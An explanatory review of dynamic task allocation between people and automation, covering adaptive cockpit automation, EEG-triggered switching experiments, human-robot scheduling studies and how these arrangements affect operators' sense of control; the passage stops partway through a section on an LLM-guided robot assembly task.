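# Dynamic task allocation between people and machines, and why delay weakens the feeling of control

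## Dividing work between people and machines, and the feeling of control

Dynamic task allocation means shifting work between a person and a machine while the work is under way. For example, an airline pilot flies the take-off by hand, switches to autopilot for the climb and takes back control before landing. A car steers itself along a motorway and alerts the driver to take the wheel at the exit. Engineers care about when these shifts happen because a badly timed one can leave nobody in control, or the person and machine working against each other. The shifts also affect the feeling of control, which is the experience of causing events by one's own actions. People tend to feel less in control when the effects of their actions are delayed and when the machine makes more of the decisions.

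### From a fixed division to a moving one

Function allocation is the decision about which tasks a person does and which a machine does. For a long time, designers made this decision once, when designing the system. In the research plan *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts (1951) and nine other psychologists compared the abilities of people and machines. They judged people better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large, long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing routine repetitive tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once.

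Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. They also thought people made poor monitors, because they get bored and sometimes fall asleep, and proposed that machines should monitor people instead. Later designers often read Fitts's list less cautiously, as a rule for giving each task to whichever side does it better.

The recipe is too rigid because it assigns each task permanently. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, points out that a person who is generally better at a task may not be better at it after a long shift or under time pressure, so "who does what" has to become "who does what and when". In his cockpit example, pilots usually handle both sideways and vertical navigation during take-off, may give the vertical part to the automation in the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take one back for the descent. None of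 the four divisions a designer could fix in advance (automating neither, only sideways, only vertical, or both) is practical.

Inagaki traces dynamic task allocation to a 1974 US Air Force project at the University of Illinois, where researchers found that the pilot and the computer chose courses of action that were each reasonable but conflicted with each other. William Rouse, who worked on these questions, concluded that many tasks need not belong to only one side, since either could do them acceptably.

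A fixed division of work also makes people worse at their share of it. Bainbridge (1983) argued this about process plants and cockpits in *Ironies of Automation*. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator to watch, and to step in when something fails. But stepping in takes manual skill, which decays without use. After a long spell of watching, an operator who once moved a process to a new setting smoothly, with a few actions, may overshoot and set it oscillating. Stepping in also takes an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one up, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

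Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An emergency also demands more skill than usual, although the operator has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest spending on training.

Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies and does not give a figure for how fast skill fades, but her paper has remained relevant. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found the same problems, even though machines had become faster and more reliable. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her idea that a solution can enlarge its own problem, applying it to training, procedures and design. One remedy Bainbridge proposed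 was to give the operator hands-on control for a short period in every shift, which is a limited form of dynamic task allocation.

### Who starts the change, and how much moves

*Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) distinguishes adaptable automation, in which the person starts a change in task allocation, from adaptive automation, in which the system starts it. Usage varies, though, and Inagaki applies "adaptive" to any reallocation that follows a rule about workload, performance or safety.

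Rouse gave the main reason for letting the system start the switching of tasks. Someone with enough spare attention to instruct and supervise an assistant could probably have done the task alone, so help that comes only on request tends to come when nobody needs it. But computers fail, and an operator who has to keep checking whether the computer is switching tasks sensibly has an extra task to do.

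The early laboratory results that Inagaki collects are mixed. In one experiment, people managed resources more efficiently when they chose when to automate a tracking task. In others, leaving the choice to people worked less well when workload could rise suddenly, and tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on. The last result is a concern for adaptable systems, because tired people are among those the automation is meant to help.

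Authority is the right to make the final decision, and whoever starts a change may not have it. For example, a system may propose to take over a task but still need the pilot's consent. Feigh and colleagues also distinguish authority from responsibility for the outcome. The researcher David Woods used the term "double bind" for the situation of an operator who is responsible for a result but isn't allowed to change how the machine works toward it.

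A person and a machine can trade control by taking turns, as when an autopilot flies and then the pilot does, or share it by acting at the same time. A driver shares control with a lane-keeping system that adds a little force to the steering wheel as the driver steers, or with a cruise control that holds the speed while the driver steers.

The level of automation is how much the machine does. It is usually measured on a ten-step scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978. Inagaki reproduces a simplified form of the scale, which runs roughly as follows.

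| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does the whole task |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it selects to |
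| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for authority. At level 5 the machine acts only if the person agrees, but at level 6 it acts unless the person objects, even if the person is just too busy to respond. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, reports a consensus that adaptive automation can sit anywhere from level 3 to level 9, so knowing only that a system is adaptive tells us little about whether the person or the machine makes the final decision.

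A single number may also not fully describe a system's level of automation, because gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out can each have their own level. The collision-warning system in airliners detects the other aircraft and works out the danger by itself, but then only tells the pilot to climb or descend. Inagaki puts both the decision and the action at level 4.

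### What sets off a change

A trigger is the signal or rule that starts a change in task allocation. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, described four bases for triggers in the cockpit: critical events, the pilot's workload, the pilot's bodily state, and a model of the pilot's performance. Feigh and colleagues sort triggers differently and add time and place. For most purposes, five kinds are enough: events, measured performance, bodily state, a model of the operator, and elapsed time.

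Suppose the number of aircraft on an air-traffic controller's screen rises from eight to sixteen in ten minutes. When should a program take over the routine job of passing departing aircraft to the neighbouring controller?

An event trigger might fire when the number of aircraft reaches twelve. This kind of trigger is the easiest to build because the system only has to detect the event, not model the controller. It therefore treats all controllers alike, even though a veteran may be comfortable with fourteen aircraft while a trainee struggles with ten.

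A trigger based on measured performance fits the individual better. The program could time the controller's replies to pilots and step in when the average climbs from four seconds to eight. But by the time the replies slow down, the overload has already begun. To catch it earlier, the program could watch a less important task, where performance may slip first. Inagaki cites a 1999 experiment by David Kaber and Jennifer Riley that used decline on a secondary task as an early warning for the main one, with good results.

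Bodily signals such as heart rate, pupil size or the brain's electrical activity can reveal strain even when the person has made no mistake. Glenn Wilson argues in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) that they are especially useful when the operator mainly monitors, because there is then very little behaviour to measure. If the controller's screen is largely automated, there may be no replies to time for minutes on end, but heart rate can still be measured. A classifier, a program trained on earlier recordings, turns the signals into an estimate of the person's state. However, sensors can be expensive and can react to momentary fluctuations, and some people dislike having a machine record their bodies all day.

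With a model of the operator, the program can act before anything has gone wrong. If each aircraft needs about 40 seconds of attention in any ten minutes, eight aircraft take 320 of the 600 seconds available, and sixteen would take 640. The program can use the flight plans to predict the shortfall and take over the transfers early. This prediction depends on the 40-second estimate, and good models are hard to build. Models can also be very crude. Bainbridge describes a 1979 study in which the computer took over decisions once one other task was waiting if the operator was controlling by hand, or once three were waiting if the autopilot was on.

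Using elapsed time to decide when the program should act requires neither a sensor nor a model. The program waits, say, 20 seconds after a transfer falls due and then makes it. This wait before an automated agent acts on a new task is called the agent delay. The weakness of this method is that a controller's pause may mean they are swamped or are holding the aircraft back on purpose.

Something also has to end the change. Feigh and colleagues note that researchers have paid less attention to how changes end than to how they start, although autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly have contributed to accidents. In the toy example, if the program takes the transfers at twelve aircraft and returns them as soon as the count falls below twelve, the job will switch back and forth when the count hovers around that number. A lower threshold for the return, perhaps nine, would stop that.

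### Felt control and how researchers measure it

None of these rules takes account of how the arrangement feels to the controller. Psychologists call felt control the sense of agency, which Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, defines as the feeling of control over actions and their consequences. Following Matthis Synofzik and colleagues, he divides it in two. The feeling of agency is the background sense of being in charge that accompanies an action when the person isn't thinking about it. The judgement of agency is a considered conclusion about who caused an outcome. The two can differ. If a person alone in a room presses a switch and something unexpected happens, they may immediately feel "that wasn't me" but judge that it must have been, because nobody else is there.

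Researchers measure the judgement of control by asking participants directly. A participant presses a key, hears a tone after a delay, and rates how far the key press caused the tone. These ratings are commonly higher when the delay is short. They are easy to collect, but participants may give the answer they think the experimenter wants.

The feeling is harder to measure, because it is faint and asking people about it turns it into a judgement. The most common indirect measure is intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. Moore and Obhi (2012), in *Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency*, describe the first experiment, which Patrick Haggard and colleagues published in 2002. Participants watched a clock hand circling on a screen and reported its position when they pressed a key or heard a tone. When the key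 press produced the tone 250 milliseconds later, they judged the press to be later and the tone earlier than when each occurred alone. When the experimenters instead made the finger move by stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse, participants perceived the movement and the tone as further apart.

Many later studies drop the clock and ask participants to estimate the length of the gap directly. Suppose a tone follows a key press by 1,500 milliseconds and the participant judges the gap to be 1,200, which is 300 too short. People misjudge short intervals anyway, so the experimenter needs a comparison to measure binding. For instance, a device could push her finger down on the key, with the tone again following 1,500 milliseconds later. If she now judges the gap to be 1,400, the binding that goes with her own voluntary action is the difference between her two estimates, 200 milliseconds.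 Researchers interpret more binding as a stronger feeling of agency, although some think it reflects the perception of cause and effect in general.

People can have control without feeling it, or feel in control when they aren't. Moore's examples of the latter include pedestrian-crossing buttons in New York, most of which do nothing because the lights run on timers. Another example is taxi drivers in St. Louis whom a sociologist watched playing dice in the 1960s. They threw hard when they needed a high number and gently when they needed a low one.

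People can also have control without feeling it, which is closer to what delay and automation may do to an operator. In a 2011 experiment that Moore and Obhi review, the participant's key press always produced the tone, but binding was weaker when the participant believed that a partner was responsible. In a 2008 experiment that Moore describes, people tapped a finger out of sight and watched the movement on a screen after a delay. The experimenters had told them that the hand on the screen might sometimes be someone else's. It was always their own, but their answers kept switching between "mine" and "the experimenter's".

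## Brain signals that switch the automation: NASA's closed-loop experiments

*Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task* (Pope, Bogart and Bartolome, 1995) describes an early working system from NASA's Langley Research Center that used bodily signals to trigger changes in automation. A person's brain activity determined whether the person or a computer did part of a simulated flight. The researchers meant it for testing designs for automated flight decks, but others soon asked whether it could also help people fly.

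### How the loop works

The participant works on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a set of computer tasks modelled on a flight crew's duties: watching gauges, managing fuel, handling communications and tracking. In the tracking task, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross in the middle of the screen. This is the task that switches between the participant and the computer.

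Electrodes on the scalp pick up the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. A computer sorts the signal into frequency bands and measures the power, or strength, of each. Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the experiment with the same basic settings, and counted 4 to 8 cycles per second as theta waves, 8 to 13 as alpha and 13 to 22 as beta. The engagement index combines the three:

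engagement index = beta power ÷ (alpha power + theta power)

*AttentivU*, a paper on a later device that gives learners feedback based on the same index, states that beta power rises with mental work, while alpha and theta power rise as people become less alert. Researchers therefore read a high ratio of beta to alpha and theta power as a sign that the person is absorbed in the task.

Suppose the computer measures 12 units of beta power, 14 of alpha and 10 of theta. The index is 12 ÷ (14 + 10) = 0.50. A minute later the participant's mind has wandered and the readings are 9, 18 and 12, so the index is 9 ÷ (18 + 12) = 0.30. (Later papers multiply the result by 20, which would turn these values into 10 and 6.)

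In Freeman's version, the computer averaged the index over 40 seconds, updated the average every two seconds and checked whether it was rising or falling. When it fell, the participant had to take the joystick. When it rose, the computer took over the tracking. Steering takes attention, which should push the index back up, so the computer takes over again. With less to do, the participant's attention drifts, the index falls and the participant has to steer again. Engineers call this negative feedback, because each change in the index triggers a response that opposes it, as a thermostat turns the heating off when a room gets warm.

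### Running the loop backwards

Pope and colleagues judged the index by how the whole loop behaved, so they didn't need to check it against a separate measure of engagement. They also reversed the loop to create positive feedback, giving participants the joystick when their index rose and taking it away when the index fell. Engaged participants then had work that kept them engaged, while those whose attention drifted had nothing to do and drifted further.

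If the index follows engagement, negative feedback should make control of the joystick switch between person and machine often and fairly regularly, while positive feedback should produce longer, more uneven stretches between switches. Reversing the rule should make little difference if the index has nothing to do with engagement, because handing over the joystick wouldn't affect the index.

Pope and colleagues tested seven definitions of the index this way, four serious candidates and three experimental controls. Beta divided by the sum of alpha and theta did best. According to Freeman, they had only six participants and reported only how the task switched back and forth. Their experiment is good evidence that the index responds to who is steering, but it didn't address whether the loop improves steering.

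Freeman tested 36 students, each in three 16-minute trials that alternated between the two kinds of feedback every four minutes. Again, only the index beta/(alpha + theta) produced consistently more switches under negative feedback; the other two, beta/alpha and 1/alpha, showed no consistent pattern. Tracking scores were available for only 18 students because of technical problems. While these students were steering, their average error was about 8% lower under negative feedback (11.07) than under positive feedback (12.03).

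The brain recordings fitted the theory less well. Negative feedback should have kept engagement within a narrow range, but beta power rose as much when the computer was steering under negative feedback as when the student was steering under positive feedback. Freeman suspected that the cause was the switching rule, which tracked whether the index was rising or falling but ignored how high it was. If someone's index is normally 0.50 but has sunk to 0.25, a slight rise to 0.30 makes the computer take the joystick away from a person who is barely paying attention. Later versions of the system instead compared the index with the person's average from a baseline recording.

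### Does the timing matter, or only the switching?

Better tracking under negative than under positive feedback is weak evidence that the loop helps. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues note in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* that positive feedback is designed to drive engagement to extremes, so negative feedback may seem to help only because positive feedback does harm. Negative feedback also switches the task between person and machine more often, and frequent short turns at the joystick might improve tracking regardless of brain activity.

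In *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) separated the two explanations by dividing 36 participants into three groups of 12. In the first group, each participant's own EEG switched the tracking task. Each participant in the second group was "yoked" to someone in the first and received the same sequence of switches, so the timing did not depend on their own state. The third group received a similar number of switches at random times. All participants also listened to high and low tones through headphones and counted the high ones.

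Frequent switching alone was not enough to explain the results, because the three groups tracked differently. Average tracking error was 8.55 for people whose own EEG drove the changes, 11.06 for their yoked partners and 10.45 for the random group. The first group did best under negative feedback, when they also counted the tones more accurately than the other two groups. They also rated their workload lower, but the printed averages for that measure are inconsistent, so only the direction is usable. Under negative feedback, the task switched between person and machine about 69 times in 16 minutes, or once every 14 seconds.

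Bailey and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that experiment, repeated the yoked comparison with 36 students and did not get the same result. People whose own EEG switched the tracking had an average error of 29.8, against 28.1 for their yoked partners, a difference well within chance. Fuel management, gauge monitoring and reported workload didn't differ reliably either. The only benefit appeared in a memory test, when the screen went blank and participants had to report what several displays had shown. Among people whose questionnaire answers suggested they trusted automation too readily, those yoked to someone else's schedule did worst.

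Why the two experiments disagree is unclear. Bailey's participants had to manage fuel by hand and catch the computer's failures on the gauges as well as do the tracking, so when they were relieved of the joystick, they may have shifted their attention to those other tasks. The groups were also small, so the first result could have been partly luck.

Outside this research group, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell also compared aid given when physiological signals showed overload with aid given at random, in a 2007 study. *Closed-loop cognitive state control*, a paper that proposes a more general system of this kind, lists supervising uninhabited vehicles and realistic air traffic control among the tasks in which physiological triggers have improved performance. The clearest proof it cites that the loop itself helps, and not just the treatment it delivers, is a 2024 randomised trial in Parkinson's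 disease of brain stimulation that adjusts to the patient's own signals.

### Giving a task back for ten minutes

A US Navy programme on adaptive cockpits produced a much simpler scheme. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects seven papers from the programme, including work by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, who published on the same question in *Human Factors* in 1996.

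The research started from the poor monitoring that Bainbridge had described. Participants did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while the computer monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. The computer was programmed to miss some, which the participants were supposed to catch. When people monitored the gauges themselves, they detected over 75% of malfunctions. When they backed up the computer, they detected about 32% of the ones it missed, and the decline was visible after about 20 minutes. Experienced pilots' detection rate fell less, from about 70% to about 55%.

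After 40 minutes of automation, the researchers gave the gauges back to some participants for a single ten-minute block. One group got them back regardless of how they were doing, on the assumption that anybody's attention would have faded by then. A second group got them back only if they had been detecting fewer than 57% of the failures. A third group never got them back.

Once the computer resumed monitoring, the first two groups detected about 60% of its failures in the next ten minutes, compared with about 30% for the third group. The gain faded over the following blocks. In another experiment, a second manual block half an hour after the first kept detection above its original level for the rest of the two-hour test. Pilots also benefited.

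This effect is more persuasive than the small gains in tracking from the EEG loop because it is larger, and the method needs no electrodes. Checking people's performance first had no measurable benefit over handing the task back on a fixed schedule. A performance trigger might still be worth using because it avoids interrupting people who are monitoring well, but a designer who only wants to restore attention could start with a fixed schedule.

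### The cost of each change

A change of control takes some effort, since the person has to notice it, work out where things stand and pick up or put down the task. The Navy researchers did not find that this effort hurt performance when control changed every ten minutes. Twenty-four non-pilots did three tasks by hand, then had one automated, then took it back. Automating one task improved performance on the others, and nobody did worse after taking it back.

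In another Navy experiment, a preliminary analysis found that participants' performance fell as the number of switches in a 20-minute session rose from 3 towards 10. Results for very short cycles are mixed. Prinzel and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which six pilots tracked best when control changed every 15 seconds rather than every 30 or 60. When other researchers repeated this with nine people in 1998, the 15-second cycle again gave the best tracking, but participants rated it as harder work, and their brain responses to tones during the task were weaker and slower. They seem to have tracked more accurately by working harder, which they may not be able to sustain through a long flight.

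A dead band, a gap between two thresholds like the one in the air-traffic example, can reduce rapid switching. If a person's baseline index is 0.40, the computer might take over the tracking only above 0.45 and return it only below 0.35. A long averaging window also helps by smoothing out noise. But both methods slow the system down. If someone's index drops abruptly from 0.50 to 0.30, a 40-second average takes 30 seconds to fall to 0.35, and a 20-second average takes 15. These delays hardly matter on a long, dull watch, but they are far too long in an emergency.

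Noise in the EEG is a persistent problem because muscle and eye movements also produce electrical signals. Prinzel and colleagues had the computer discard any segment of about two and a half seconds in which the voltage was too high for more than a quarter of the time. *Toward a Hybrid Passive BCI for the Modulation of Sustained Attention* reports that the engagement index was unstable when designers used it to control games. It describes a classifier that replaces the single cut-off with several thresholds set for each person during calibration.

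There is also some doubt about what the index measures. *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks* cites uses of it to measure both sustained attention and mental workload, which are different things. In one real-flight experiment, the index was higher in difficult conditions, when pilots also missed more of the tones they were listening for. A high value may therefore mean that a person is too absorbed in one task to notice other things. If so, that would still be a good time for the computer to take over some of the work, but "engagement" would be a misleading name for what the loop keeps steady.

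A change of control can also surprise the operator. Prinzel quotes a 1994 warning from Charles Billings and David Woods, two critics of cockpit automation, that self-adapting automation was a potentially serious threat to the authority pilots need to be responsible for safety. The usual remedy is to announce the change. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a US Army review comparing the founding research with work from 2013 to 2023, recommends clear signals of when and why control is moving, and ample warning before the automation withdraws.

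### Letting the operator choose

Adaptable automation avoids the surprise because the person makes the switch. Bailey and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with the same tasks. Participants wore no electrodes and pressed the space bar whenever they wanted the computer to do the tracking for ten seconds. Yoked partners received the same periods of help without asking.

The people who could choose had a larger average error in the fuel task than their partners, 182.8 against 127.7, and rated their workload higher, at 73.5 against 60.5 on a 100-point questionnaire. Bailey and colleagues concluded that deciding when to get help had become one more task. In the first experiment, people whose EEG switched the automation had reported about 20% less workload than those who pressed the bar, though performance didn't differ reliably between the two groups. Most of those who could press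 the bar used the automation only about 7% of the time.

The people who asked for help most often also did worst on the tracking task. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to the distraction of asking, but people who were already struggling with the task also had more reason to press the bar for help.

The Navy researchers had found the opposite. In their experiment comparing different numbers of switches, switching harmed performance less when participants made the choice than when the computer imposed the same pattern on someone else, even though an on-screen warning preceded the computer's changes. The length of the help may explain the disagreement. One request gave two minutes of automatic tracking in the Navy experiment but only ten seconds in Bailey's, a small benefit for the effort of deciding. Bailey and colleagues doubted whether ten seconds was the right length. They had taken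 it from the average in their EEG experiment, where participants got the help without having to do anything.

The operator and the system can share the choice, with the operator approving or vetoing the system's changes. In one Navy experiment, the computer returned the gauge monitoring to participants whose detection had fallen below 57%. One group had to accept this, while another could refuse. Early results showed similar gains in monitoring for both groups, so letting people refuse seems to have done little to reduce the benefit. The researchers suggested that it might be best for the system to decide when people are overloaded, and for people to decide when the workload is low and they have attention to spare for the decision.

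A system can also combine different kinds of triggers, so that one makes up for the weaknesses of another. In *Implementing adaptive function allocation*, Scallen and Hancock (2001) had pilots track, monitor systems and identify targets in a simulator, and adjusted the automation based on both the pilots' performance and events in the mission. Tracking predictably gets worse when a target first appears on the surface, and the extra automation countered this. Monitoring also improved, although it was never automated. However, tracking became more variable when the computer took over only part of it.

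### Robot arms that help when the operator is frustrated

None of these experiments measured how much control people felt they had. Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked about this directly in *Affective Shared Autonomy*. Their 30 participants operated a pair of robot arms by moving two handles while watching the robots through a camera. The participants put blocks in a cup, fitted test tubes into a rack, and held a tube with one arm while dropping a block into it with the other.

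Ten people worked without help. Ten received help according to spatial rules about the task, and ten received it when a computer classified them as frustrated, stressed, tired or sad. The computer used heart signals, arm movements and video of the face. To avoid reacting to brief changes, it waited until the estimated probability of these states had stayed above a threshold for one second, and it left a minimum interval between episodes of help. It then planned a path to the object and moved one of the robot arms along it. The matching handle moved too, so the operator could feel that the machine had taken over. The other arm stayed under manual control, and the operator could stop the help at any time.

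Afterwards, the participants rated their overall control from 0 to 10. The average was 7.40 when help followed the operator's state, 6.50 when it followed the spatial rules and 5.80 when there was no help. Ratings of how well they had mastered the task were in the same order, at 8.40, 7.10 and 6.10. Ratings of how directly the robots responded to steering hardly differed.

This goes against the simple expectation that people feel less in control the more a machine does. These ratings are considered judgements, which people may base partly on how well the task went. Someone who has just fitted a row of test tubes into a rack with some help may feel more in control than someone who has fumbled alone. The ratings are weaker evidence of how much agency people felt while an arm was moving by itself.

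The evidence is thin, however. Each group had ten people and the differences weren't tested statistically, so the order of the averages could be chance. The computer's estimates also matched the operators' own descriptions of their state only about 26% of the time. That figure covers the whole range of states, and the trigger only had to distinguish bad ones from the rest, but we still don't know how often help came when someone was frustrated. Liang and colleagues had no yoked group that received the same help at unrelated times, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the help's timing from the effect of its amount.

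Some of the old problems also came back. Participants concentrating on the camera view overlooked the on-screen messages announcing the help, and the person and the machine sometimes briefly worked against each other. People whose help followed their state were slightly less satisfied overall than those whose help followed the spatial rules. Liang and colleagues thought this was because the state-based help was less predictable at first.

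## Who hands out the work: experiments in assembly and firefighting

In the EEG experiments, a rule moved a single task back and forth between a person and a computer. Many teams have several jobs, several people and machines that could do them, and must choose who assigns the work. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, tested whether people want to assign the work themselves. They worried that factory workers would feel devalued if an algorithm told them what to do, and expected people to be happiest with partial control.

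### Building a Lego model with a robot

In the main experiment, first published in 2014, 24 participants each worked with a mobile robot and a human assistant, played by an experimenter, to build a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Each kit involved two jobs, fetching and checking it and building it, which made 16 jobs in all. The participant and the assistant could do both kinds of job, but the robot could only fetch. Only one worker could use a station at a time, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

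Every participant worked under three conditions, in varying order. In the manual condition, participants assigned all 16 jobs. In the semi-autonomous condition, they picked their own jobs and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the autonomous condition, the robot assigned everything. The robot always decided the order of the jobs, so the conditions differed only in who assigned them.

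The robot used a scheduling algorithm called Tercio, which starts by spreading the work evenly. If C(a, j) is the time worker a needs for job j, and A(a, j) is 1 when worker a has that job and 0 otherwise, the aim is to find the assignment that makes the busiest worker's total as small as possible:

minimise the largest Σⱼ C(a, j) × A(a, j) over all workers a

Suppose the participant has 320 seconds of work, the assistant 220 and the robot 240. Moving a 40-second job from the participant to the assistant changes the totals to 280, 260 and 240, so the largest falls from 320 to 280. Tercio then simulates the work, checking that each job fits with those already scheduled. If the whole schedule takes too long, it tries the next-best assignment. The researchers ran Tercio for 25 rounds and used the best result. They had timed each participant on every kit beforehand, and gave these times both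 to the robot and to the participants who had to plan.

| Who assigned the jobs | Average planning time | Average building time |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| Participant chose their own jobs, robot assigned the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| Robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

Most of the time saved was in planning. Building was about 11% faster when the robot assigned everything than when the participant did. Participants planned only once in each condition, so they might have planned faster with more practice.

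Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the jobs, and least willing when they had to assign them all themselves. One called planning for three workers "a headache". Another felt there was something "soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Gombolay and colleagues noted in 2014 that some participants suggested having the robot assign the jobs but letting people override it, which none of the conditions allowed.

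### What the preference shows

Letting the robot plan took less effort and was faster, so it is hard to tell whether participants liked the saved effort or the speed. Gombolay and colleagues conclude that people care more about being on an efficient team than about having a say in the schedule. To test that, they would have needed a robot with full authority that planned badly.

Their second experiment replaced the robot with a human co-leader, who fetched at the robot's slow pace and pretended to plan with pen and paper while Tercio did the scheduling out of sight. Another 24 participants were again most satisfied with the team's performance when the co-leader assigned everything, but their willingness to work with the co-leader again didn't differ reliably between conditions. So avoiding the chore of planning can't be the whole explanation, since the human co-leader spared people the same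 chore. Perhaps a slow robot that can only fetch seems much more useful once it also plans well, whereas people already expect a human colleague to be able to plan.

People also planned differently with the robot. When they chose only their own jobs, they took on about 12% more work than the robot would have given them. With the human co-leader, they took on about 11% less. Gombolay and colleagues suspect the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take. Abuhaimed, Karaoglu and Sen (2023), in *Choosing the Task Allocator*, similarly note that people often can't judge their own competence accurately. An algorithm that has measured everyone's speed has an advantage here, unless its measurements are wrong or out of date.

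Would people still give up authority to a worse scheduler? In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (Gombolay, 2018), nurses and doctors on a labour ward received good and bad recommendations from a robot or a computer. After the quality changed, those advised by the robot were better than those advised by the computer at relying on the advice only when it was good. This suggests that experts can notice when a machine's plans get worse, at least if they are free to reject them. The Lego builders could not reject the machine's plans in the autonomous condition.

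The Lego participants were also mostly students and young professionals, whose jobs the robot didn't threaten, and they worked with it for only one 90-minute session. Tausch and Kluge (2020), in *The best task allocation process is to decide on one's own*, found contrary evidence in an online experiment about a fictional production job. People who allocated the work themselves reported more autonomy and more "task identity", the sense of doing a whole, recognisable piece of work. But the production was imaginary, so a poor allocation didn't slow anyone down.

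### Passing on the morally sensitive decisions

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, suggest that the preference Gombolay found might change when the decisions are moral. Their 72 participants supervised a simulated firefighting robot as it searched 14 offices for victims. The simulation was based on the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's work with a real robot. It involved four kinds of decision: whether to keep searching or switch to fighting the fire, whether to put out a fire or evacuate a victim first, whether to send firefighters in to find the fire's source, and whether to send them in to rescue someone critically injured.

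The agent kept a decision if its moral sensitivity was low and passed it to the participant if it was high. To predict moral sensitivity, the researchers asked expert firefighters which features of a situation mattered, then had 54 people rate situations that varied in those features. They fitted a formula for each kind of decision. The one for sending in a rescuer is:

moral sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.050 × R − 1.91 × T − 0.48 × D

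R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. With 50 minutes left, a high temperature and a distant victim, the result is 6.47 − 2.50 = 3.97. With 20 minutes left instead, it is 5.47.

Each participant worked with two versions of the agent. One handed over any decision that scored above 3.5, and the other only those above 5.0. At a score of 3.97, only the first would hand over the rescue decision, but at 5.47 both would. The researchers chose thresholds on either side of 4.2, the point at which the raters stopped feeling comfortable with a machine deciding. The agent with the lower threshold handed over about 71% of decisions and the other about 19%. Participants could always take a decision back or return it to the agent, so they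 kept the final authority.

Participants rated the agent that involved them more as more morally trustworthy, 5.81 against 5.44 out of 7, and overrode its allocations less often. Their trust in the agents' competence didn't differ reliably. The share of victims they rescued didn't either, so unlike the Lego builders, they didn't have to choose between involvement and an efficient team. Only 38 of the 72 noticed any difference between the agents. Of these, 22 preferred the one that left more decisions to them, 11 preferred the other and 5 had no preference.

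Verhagen and colleagues also scored meaningful human control, the idea that people should understand and be able to influence a machine's behaviour enough to remain responsible for it. They measured how well participants could keep up with the operation, how much they knew about the situation, how well they understood the agent, whether they intervened appropriately, and how morally responsible they held themselves and the agent. The score was the lowest of these five measures, on the principle that control is only as good as its weakest part.

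The average score was 51% with the agent that passed on more decisions and 47% with the other. This small difference depends partly on the scoring. With the more autonomous agent, participants lost marks if they failed to take back decisions rated 4.2 or higher, whereas the other agent passed those decisions to them automatically. Even so, participants took back only 27% of the decisions that the researchers thought they should have.

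The information the agent gave people affected how often they let it decide. One group saw only the basic facts and the predicted moral sensitivity. Another also saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, and a third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. The third group took more decisions back, especially highly sensitive ones that the more autonomous agent had kept. Their trust in the agent didn't change reliably. In interviews, people who had seen consequences or feature contributions often said they had stepped in because a human should be in control or responsible, but nobody in the first group gave that reason.

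These results contradict Gombolay's less directly than they may seem to. Both firefighting agents made the initial allocations, and no condition left all the allocating to the participant. Someone could be happy for a machine to assign the work and still want it to give them the hardest decisions.

### Telling the robot what to do

A person can also influence the allocation by asking. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026), 14 people worked with a robot arm to assemble two tangrams, pictures made from flat coloured shapes. Participants could place any available piece and tell the robot their preferences aloud, such as "Finish the left figure, I'll do the right one".

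OpenAI's GPT-5.1 language model turned each request into a number for every piece: 0.01 if the person wanted the robot to place it, 100 if the person wanted to place it themselves, and 1 if they stated no preference. The system multiplied this number by others for distance and availability to get a score, and the robot took the piece with the lowest score above zero. Pieces that were already in place or not yet available scored zero, so the robot skipped them.

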